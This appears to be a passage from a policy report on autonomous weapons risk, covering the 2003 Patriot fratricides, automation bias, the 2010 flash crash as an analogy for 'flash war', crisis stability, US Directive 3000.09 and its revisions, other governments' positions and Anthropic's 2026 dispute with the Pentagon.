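People can often stop a fast weapon from repeating a mistake, but they are much worse at preventing the first one. The number of further mistakes depends on how fast the weapon fires and how long its crew takes to notice the problem. Some of the best evidence comes from 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft while their crews were at the controls. Researchers studying the harder case, in which two sides' machines react to each other, have mostly relied on a comparison with the stock market crash of May 2010.

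### Damage before someone steps in

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) asked whether autonomous weapons could be safe, leaving aside whether they could be lawful. He assumed that such a weapon would work properly most of the time, perhaps more reliably than a person. He was concerned about its "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before anyone can correct it.

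The number of shots a faulty weapon fires before people stop it is roughly its rate of fire multiplied by the time they need to notice the fault and intervene, up to the number of shots it carries. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launcher holds 16 missiles and fires two a minute, and a software fault makes it treat friendly aircraft as hostile. If the crew needs 90 seconds to notice and another 30 to shut it down, it fires four missiles at friendly aircraft. If nobody could stop it, it would fire all 16 in eight minutes.

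| Shots per minute | A person approves each shot | A person can halt it within two minutes | Nobody can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Above eight shots a minute, the supervisor makes no difference, despite having the same authority as before. The Phalanx can empty its magazine in less than half a minute, so a supervisor who takes that long to react can't stop any of those shots. The figure of one wrong shot in the second column is also optimistic, because it holds only if the crew finds out what the first missile hit before approving another.

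Scharre compared four weapons that could all use the same sensor to find radars. A faulty HARM missile can hit one wrong target, and only if that target is in front of it during its short flight. A faulty Harpy can also hit only one wrong target, but it has hours to find one, and the crew may be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air. The other two weapons were hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. With one, a person must approve each target and so can stop the drone after the first bad hit. The other selects its own targets and could keep hitting wrong ones until it ran out of missiles.

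Identical weapons also share their flaws. If 50 of the unsupervised launchers had the same fault, they could fire 800 missiles at friendly aircraft. Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make the same mistake, and he saw the variety among people as a natural protection against mass failure. He is probably right about soldiers who judge a situation for themselves, but this is less clear for soldiers who have all learned to trust the same kind of screen.

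### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The computer of an American Patriot battery tracking the aircraft classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names as Kevin Main and David Williams.

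The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Several things had gone wrong:

1. The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
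2. Aircraft carry a device that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.
3. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.
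4. The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The board found that the crew had obeyed the rules for self-defence. It also thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So a person was in the loop and followed the Army's training, but the result was worse than if the crew had waited a little longer.

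British investigators traced the missing reply to a fault in one aircraft. A panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which Scharre quotes, thought the problem was wider. The panel said the identification system had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already revealed this. It was still puzzled about why nobody had fixed the system.

### The Hornet

After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. But on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

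There are two accounts of how this happened. In Scharre's, which draws on correspondence with the Army researcher John Hawley, a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the system from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this made it fire. The operator either did not know that it would or had forgotten. The missile flew towards a false target and, for reasons the Army never established, hit the Hornet. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the Hornet for an Iraqi missile.

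The accounts disagree about whether people misjudged the target or activated a machine that then fired by itself. Scharre writes elsewhere in his report that humans were in the loop on both occasions, which does not fit his description of the second. If the investigation was right, the case also weakens his argument that people make different mistakes, because three groups of people in three places made the same one.

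Scharre credits the crews with keeping two accidents from becoming many, because they could take back control once they knew something was wrong. An incident the day after the Tornado was shot down gives this some support. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar. The underlying problem had not gone away, so a Patriot with nobody to halt it might well have fired again. But putting the batteries on standby did not prevent the second shootdown, ten days after the first, and may even have helped cause it by adding a step that the operator misunderstood.

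### Why crews believe the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. Army researchers found an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot crews, and an internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". A person with this much trust in a system is not much of a safeguard either in the loop, where they approve whatever appears, or on the loop, where they see no reason to intervene.

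The crews had no good way of knowing how often the computer was wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion. If the computer had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for an anti-radiation missile, it would have raised about four false alarms. If Iraq had also fired one such missile, four of the five alarms would have been false, even though the computer had classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. A crew that has trained mainly on real threats will expect most alarms to be genuine. The British board found that training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

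Even a crew that knew the odds might have fired, because waiting would have put their own lives at risk instead of someone else's.

Scharre also gives examples of people who did stop a mistake. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E over Serbia were guiding a bomb by its camera towards what headquarters had told them was a radar. The picture became clear 12 seconds before impact, and the target looked like a church steeple. The weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

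The F-15E crew could see the target, and Petrov knew what a real first strike should look like, so both had some evidence besides the automated system's assessment. The Patriot crew had a symbol on a screen, no reply from the aircraft and a poor connection to anyone who might have had better information. This difference mattered more than the time available, since twelve seconds were enough over Serbia and a minute was too short in Kuwait.

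C-RAM, the American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells over bases, applies the lesson fairly well. Its computer automatically marks out a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and a person must confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar shell before the gun fires. The two checks can fail for different reasons. But the operator has very little time, and one operator described the job as just pressing a button. Whether the human confirmation is a real check depends on how often operators decide not to press it, and Scharre gives no figure.

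### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually because of how a system is built. He argued that this is true of systems that are both complex, so that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. If a complex system has some slack, people can usually improvise.

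Perrow's standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. The reactor then shut itself down. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, as designed, but the valve failed to close again, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one stuck open. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost a billion dollars.

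Modern weapons are at least as complex. Scharre reports that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35's 24 million lines would contain between 2,400 and 12,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but engineers cannot test every combination of circumstances to find the rest. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line, all their computer systems shut down. Every engineer on the programme must have known about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

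Even a small chance of failure adds up when a weapon has many opportunities to fail. With 60 Patriot batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board thought the number of times a battery observed a friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If a weapon with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a wrong attack had two million such encounters, it would attack its own side about 200 times. The real Patriots did far better, shooting down two friendly aircraft in millions of encounters. But they engaged only 11 times during the whole invasion, so nearly one in five engagements was against a friendly aircraft. Both rates are correct, but the first makes the weapon look much safer.

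People are also bad at estimating such risks. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost another shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

Other researchers have studied what they call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. These organisations train people thoroughly, worry constantly about what might go wrong, and treat a near miss as a warning to act on. The US Navy's submarine force is a good example. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After the Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme that checks design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, the Scorpion,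 which had never been certified under the programme.

Scharre doubted that armed forces could apply this standard to autonomous weapons across many services and countries. He noted that the Soviet and Russian navies had far more submarine accidents. Governments have every reason to handle nuclear weapons carefully, yet in 2007 a B-52 carried six of them across the United States without its crew knowing, and they sat unguarded on the aircraft until the next day. War is a further difficulty because armed forces cannot practise against an enemy's real tactics beforehand.

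The Patriot cases fit both theories, though Scharre uses them mainly to support Perrow's. The second shootdown looks like a normal accident, with interference, a confusing control and a missile that hit something nobody had aimed at. The first does not, because Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training and the Army knew that the identification system worked badly. A high-reliability organisation would have treated those exercises as near misses and fixed the problem. Scharre himself says that the identification failure and the crew's excessive trust were preventable. Perrow may still be right that some accident would have happened eventually, but that does little to excuse the first shootdown.

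### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

An air defence battery has only one set of programs that can go wrong, but when competitors' programs react to each other, no single engineer has seen all of them. Trading programs interact this way every day in financial markets, and on 6 May 2010 their interactions contributed to the "flash crash" in US stocks.

The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. All times are Eastern.

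| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 | Worries about European debt have pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Waiting offers to buy E-Minis have shrunk from nearly $6bn that morning to $2.65bn |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1bn |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, take on some of the contracts and build up a holding of about 3,300 |
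| 2:41–2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrink to about $58m |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise |
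| 2:45–3:00 | Individual shares go through a second crash. Some sell for a penny, others for $100,000 |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling, in a rising market |
| 3:00–3:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

The fund's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program was set to sell 1,800 in the next. The high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which increased the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. The program therefore sold faster just as the real buyers were disappearing. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand.

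No one has shown that any of these programs malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-Mini transaction on that day and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern during the crash. These traders and similar intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The cause remains disputed. American prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with manipulating the market, and Scharre points to research that found several causes at once.

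The five-second halt was automatic. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software stops trading when a chain of orders would move the price too far, which for the E-Mini meant six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through, and the market reopened with an auction. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the regulators concluded that a pause gives people time to rethink and algorithms time to reset. Five seconds gives people little time to rethink, so resetting the algorithms was probably more important.

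People played a larger role in the second crash, and at first they made it worse. Many firms' trading systems had shut off automatically when prices fell too far, and staff had to decide whether to turn them back on. They could not tell whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many reduced their offers or left the market, which removed still more buyers.

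### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre thought something similar could happen between armed forces. Unexpected interactions between the two sides' weapons could start a "flash war" that escalated before people could intervene. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* makes the same comparison, and adds that neither side could train for or test such a sequence beforehand, because rivals do not share their software.

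A flash war could start without anyone programming an attack. Under a rule Scharre calls "fail-dangerous", a drone that loses contact with its controllers attacks only targets they have already approved, but may shoot back to protect itself. Suppose two countries patrol a border with drones that follow this rule, and jamming cuts off both groups. One drone misclassifies a sharp turn as an attack and fires. The others fire back, which their rules count as self-defence. If each exchange of fire takes 20 seconds and reaching someone who can order a halt takes ten minutes, there is time for 30 exchanges.

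Ammunition and distance limit how far such a clash can escalate, which the comparison with markets tends to hide. A trading program can sell the same contract thousands of times, but a drone can fire each missile only once. If each side had 16 missiles in the area and used one per exchange, both would run out after 16 exchanges, or a little over five minutes, and reinforcements would need time to fly there. The machines could therefore start a battle by themselves, but it would become a war only if people sent more forces or governments had automated that decision too. Cyber weapons come closer to the speed of the market, since they don't run out and have no distance to cover.

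The analogy's bigger weakness is that it seems to understate the danger of war. The exchange could halt everybody's trading at once, and after the market closed, the exchanges and their regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No one can do either in a war. As Scharre puts it, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". Telephoning the rival government might not help either. The Soviet Union had a hotline to Washington in 1983, but an American denial of an attack would have been worthless, because a real attacker would have denied it too.

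Each side can still build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, such as a limit of four shots before a person has to approve more. If only one side does this, its drones are at a disadvantage after the fourth shot, and an enemy that learns of the limit can use up the shots with decoys. But one side's restraint is enough to slow the exchange, unlike in the market, where traders who stopped buying made the crash worse. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about the learning systems their armed forces deploy. This could help a government believe afterwards that the first shot had been an accident, though it would not stop a battle in progress.

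### Striking first in a crisis

Even if no weapon ever fires by mistake, fast weapons may make people more willing to start a war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued from the experience of the Cold War and remotely controlled drones that autonomous weapons would spread easily, lead to an arms race and make crises less stable. A crisis is stable if neither side thinks it would gain by attacking first.

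Suppose a government expects to lose 100 points if it is attacked first and 60 if it attacks first, since it would still have to fight a war. If neither side attacks, it loses nothing. It does better by waiting unless it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60/100, or 60 per cent. Now suppose both sides have swarms that are hard to detect and can destroy much of an enemy's force within minutes. The government might then lose 150 points if it is attacked first and only 50 if it attacks first, so the threshold falls to 33 per cent. The figures are invented, but any weapon that favours whoever shoots first would lower the threshold. Each government also knows that its rival has made the same calculation, which gives it another reason to expect an attack.

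The stakes are highest if such weapons threaten nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association warns that conventional autonomous weapons could cause nuclear instability if they put nuclear weapons or their command systems at risk, or if a government believed they did. RAND (2020) expected autonomous weapons to bring significant risks of escalation in a future confrontation between the United States and Russia, and urged policymakers to consider early whether the military benefits justified those risks.

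How much this matters depends on the weapon. A swarm that only defends a ship reduces the damage from being attacked first, which makes waiting safer. Scharre was most worried about drones that can return to base. A Harpy can't come back, so launching one is already a decision to destroy something, and a commander has no reason to do it before the fighting starts. A reusable armed drone can patrol for weeks during a crisis. If it chooses its own targets, it may in effect start the war by attacking a legitimate target before leaders have decided to fight.

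Uncrewed aircraft can also make a crisis easier to end, because shooting one down kills nobody. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a strike in response and then called it off. He said he did so ten minutes before the attack was due, because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

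## What rules did governments set for their own weapons?

The United States had the most detailed public rules for autonomous weapons of any government at the Geneva talks in 2016. Senior officials had to approve most such weapons twice, and engineers had to test them under realistic conditions, but the rules did not forbid any. Britain and the Netherlands had made promises about human control, while Russia and China had disclosed no rules. A government can change its own rules, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the American ones within 90 days.

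### Directive 3000.09 in 2016

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report calling for a ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no other country had yet announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons. Writing for a campaign group, Gubrud argued in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that the directive presumed the United States would develop and use such weapons. American diplomats rejected that reading. In April 2016 Meier told the Geneva meeting that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" future weapons of this kind, and only adds requirements to the normal process for buying weapons.

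Meier described the directive accurately. It set out what officials should check and did not address whether the country should want such weapons. But a commander who wanted one had a way to get it, so in practice the directive was much closer to permission than to a ban.

The Department of Defense exempted three kinds of weapon from senior review in the 2012 text, and they went through only the ordinary approvals:

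- Semi-autonomous weapons, such as homing missiles. If an uncrewed aircraft carries them, its designers must make sure that it does not start choosing new targets when it loses its radio link.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This covers the Phalanx and the Patriot. They may not select people as targets.
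- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

The directive required senior review of all other autonomous weapons it covered. It did not cover mines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim, or cyber weapons.

Three officials had to approve a weapon before formal development began and again before it entered service: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons (Frank Kendall in 2016), and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

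### A radar-hunting drone goes through the process

Imagine that the Air Force wants a reusable drone with four missiles. It would patrol a large area for ten hours and attack any enemy air defence radar that switched on. Under the 2012 directive, it would go through five steps:

1. **Classification.** If an operator gave the drone the position of one known radar, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt. This operator gives it only a type of radar and an area, so the drone selects the target. It is not defending a crewed base, and its missiles can kill, so no exemption applies.
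2. **First review.** The three officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and guards against failures and hackers. The drone must finish an attack within the time its commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions. There must also be a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review.
3. **Testing.** Engineers check the software and hardware, then test the drone against an opponent who adapts. For this drone, that should include decoys, jamming, radars that switch off halfway through an attack, and airport radars nearby. The engineers also have to look for behaviour that nobody designed.
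4. **Second review.** The officials now judge test results instead of plans. They check that trained operators can understand the display and switch functions off, and that lawyers have finished their review.
5. **Service.** After each software change, engineers repeat tests to show that the safety features still work. A commander who wants to use the drone in a way the officials have not approved, for example against trucks, must ask them first.

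The directive requires testing to a "sufficient standard", given the harm a mistake could do, and leaves the officials to decide what that means. A high standard takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone attacks a wrong target in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000. They could run most of these trials in a simulator, but the result would then depend on how well the simulator imitates an enemy who is trying to deceive the drone.

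With small changes, the drone would not have needed the senior review. A version that only jammed radars would have been exempt, as would one that attacked only the individual radars an operator had picked. In urgent cases, the three officials could also ask the deputy defence secretary to waive everything in the review except the legal check. Such requests are most likely in wartime, when there is the least time to find out how a new weapon fails.

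Outsiders can't tell how strictly Pentagon officials apply the weapons review process. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public does not know how many weapons officials have approved or turned down.

### The revision of 2023

In January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the directive with a new version that added a flow chart, a working group to advise weapon developers, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits. Human Rights Watch complained that it still allowed waivers and left important terms ambiguous.

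The new Department of Defense text is stricter in some ways. The radar-hunting drone would now have to limit its attacks to the area its commander intends, as well as the intended time. With this change, the Pentagon accepted part of Moyes's argument for meaningful human control without adopting that standard. Reviewers must also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Under the text, a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific group that an operator has selected. This prevents an operator from "selecting" every radar of a certain model in a whole country.

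Other changes loosened the rules. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships against objects are now exempt from senior review. An uncrewed ship like the Sea Hunter could therefore carry an automatic gun against missiles without that review, even with no crew to protect. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs took over the chairman's role in the reviews. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, though another paragraph still requires one. Cyber weapons remained outside the directive. Michael Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed them.

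The Pentagon's directive now requires senior review for a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends a weapon to work, not on what its software can do. In July 2026 an article in Just Security pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are in service as semi-autonomous ones "by doctrine and policy alone". A commander could turn such a weapon from an exempt one into one that needs review just by giving a different order. The directive forbids this without approval but relies on the commander to obey.

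### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before then. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a chance each year to loosen the rules.

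Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the hurry. In a letter, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also quotes the letter, in which Gallego warned of attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He wrote that an ally might close its bases to American forces after such an attack, and that an enemy who knew this might trick a hastily built weapon into carrying one out. Even a government that cares only about military advantage therefore has a reason to test its weapons properly.

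The memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but, as Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out, does not specify who should provide it. The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon has finished the rewrite. The 2023 text is the latest public version.

Congress may put some of the rules into law, which would prevent a future defence secretary from cancelling them with a signature, as they can a directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a way for people to stop them and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, much as the high-reliability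 organisations described earlier do. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters wanted to make autonomous weapons safer without reducing their number.

### Britain, the Netherlands, Russia and China

Other governments had announced much less by 2016. The radar-hunting drone shows how much each position would have ruled out.

| Government | Rule or promise in 2016 | Could it field the radar-hunting drone? |
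|---|---|---|
| United States | Two senior reviews, testing and a legal review | Yes, with approval or a waiver |
| Britain | No weapons without any human control | Probably, depending on what "control" meant |
| Netherlands | No deployment without meaningful human control | Only if commanders kept such control, perhaps by limiting the area and time |
| France | No development or use unless the weapon could obey the laws of war in complex surroundings | Only if it passed that test |
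| Russia | None disclosed | Nothing disclosed ruled it out |
| China | None disclosed | Nothing disclosed ruled it out |

Britain's pledge sounded stricter than the American directive, but Britain defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that neither the drone nor the Harpy would have counted as one. British diplomats told the April meeting that a ban was unnecessary as long as governments made sure, before approving a weapon, that it could be used lawfully. They also wanted to keep existing "highly automated" weapons out of the discussion.

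The Dutch announced a new policy at the same meeting. Wareham records that they would not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but could not support a moratorium either, and that they promised to review the policy in five years. The policy was the clearest restriction any of these six governments offered, because it used the campaigners' standard and did not depend on the machine being able to understand orders. But it applied only to deployment, so it left room for research and development. The Dutch also believed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so they did not expect the restriction to require giving up any weapons at the time.

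Chinese and Russian diplomats mostly responded to other governments. Both declined to define an autonomous weapon, and the Russians asked what "meaningful human control" and "lethality" meant. Neither delegation explained its country's policy on developing such weapons. Their silence left American officials free to assume the worst, as Work and Kendall were inclined to do, but it did not prove that either country was planning to build them.

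### Can a government review its own weapons?

Many governments were already bound by a more general rule. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it can be aimed at a military target. Russia and China are parties to the protocol, so they have this duty. The United States is not a party, but it conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

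Autonomous weapons are harder for the lawyers to review because whether they are lawful depends so much on where an army uses them. A sensible reviewer would approve the radar-hunting drone only for certain surroundings. The lawyers would also need to know how often it mistakes one signal for another, which they can learn only from the engineers' tests.

In April 2016 the Chinese delegation agreed that these reviews had some value, but criticised them as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" with a record of failures. It asked whether states had reviewed biological and cyber weapons before using them. Brazil agreed, and questioned whether a protocol written about human actions could apply to machines. India added that not all states carried out reviews, and asked those that did how often they had rejected a weapon.

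India's question is a good test because a review that never rejects anything may be a formality. But even a strict review could produce few rejections if engineers know what the lawyers will refuse and drop bad designs before anyone reviews them.

China was not very open itself, but its objection is sound, because the government that wants the weapon also tests it, judges it and decides what to publish. The protocol does not require a state to publish its reviews, and no international body checks them. The American process reduces the problem somewhat by requiring three officials with different responsibilities to agree. But all three serve the same president, and the deputy secretary can waive the process.

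Meier proposed improving the reviews. The United States suggested that states write a non-binding document on good practice, covering policy, technical, legal and operational checks, and the Dutch suggested a similar guide. Such guidance would have helped countries with no review process or a poor one. It would not have answered China's objection, because each government would still have been reviewing its own weapons.

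### What a national rule can do in a race

A national rule does little to stop a race because it binds only the government that wrote it. The American directive would not reassure a Chinese planner, because it let the United States field autonomous weapons whenever three officials agreed. The Dutch promise was more restrictive, but Russia and China did not fear the Netherlands, and other governments had no way to check that it kept its promise.

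The rule can still help a government understand its own weapons. Realistic tests against a clever opponent before a weapon enters service can correct the kind of overconfidence that hurt both states in the two-state game. A government benefits from this even if its rivals do no testing. Requiring such tests also gives a cautious officer a rule to cite when a superior wants to hurry.

Rules also create habits that can be stricter than the text, and for years American practice was probably more cautious than American rules required. Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop," as CSIS noted, but Kendall and others assumed that the rules required something like it, and the Air Force has promised to keep a human in the loop for its new uncrewed fighters.

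Habits depend on people and money, however. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing by two-thirds, even though the Senate committee wanted to give that office more to do. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The 2023 directive requires weapons to comply with the department's AI principles, so poor compliance weakens the directive even if its text stays the same.

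The Pentagon is also under more pressure to move quickly. Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission is to help "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A review that suits one expensive drone may be too slow for cheap ones whose software changes every few weeks. If so, the Pentagon will have to hire more testers, test less, or field the drones later.

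### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to set limits. In 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered the department to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a security danger.

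Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic was willing to let the armed forces use Claude for other purposes. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A commander who relies on a model in battle needs to know that its maker will not alter it or switch it off. According to Small Wars Journal, Trump's June memorandum later told agencies to write contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval, and made commanders personally accountable for how they use AI.

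Anthropic and the Pentagon each had a reasonable concern. A company may know better than its customer how often its model fails, but voters did not choose the company to decide how the country fights. "Any lawful use" is a very broad permission, because the American directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Anthropic was asking for a limit that would last even if the Pentagon changed its policy, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to be able to set one.

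Courts have disagreed about the government's two designations, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other two to one, accepting the government's argument about the company's influence over its models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that the September ruling still stood.

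These cases are about whether the government may penalise Anthropic, not whether it must accept the company's limits. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Under the June memorandum, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy, with exceptions of up to a year. A supplier can therefore impose a limit only while its product is hard to replace. If all the leading AI companies insisted on the same limit, it would be much harder for the Pentagon to refuse, but each company could then win contracts by dropping the limit first.

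## Could a ban have stopped the race?

A ban in 2015 or 2016 might have kept small autonomous weapons that hunt people out of most armies, but it probably would not have stopped the major powers from automating their other weapons. A software update can turn a legal remote-controlled drone into an illegal autonomous one, so a government could sign the treaty and keep the means to break it. The bigger problem, judging by earlier bans, is that armies have rarely given up a weapon they expected to help them win.

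### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, had opposed a ban since 2012, when he wrote *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. He wrote about it again in July 2015, the week the researchers' open letter came out. The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr, in *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice*, quotes Ackerman's central claim that "no letter, UN declaration, or even a formal ban" would prevent people from building such robots.

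Ackerman's argument was mainly about commercial demand. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* quotes him on quadcopters, which companies want to fly longer, carry more and need less supervision. Armies want the same improvements. Nobody will stop that research for a treaty, so most parts of an autonomous weapon will be on sale whatever diplomats agree.

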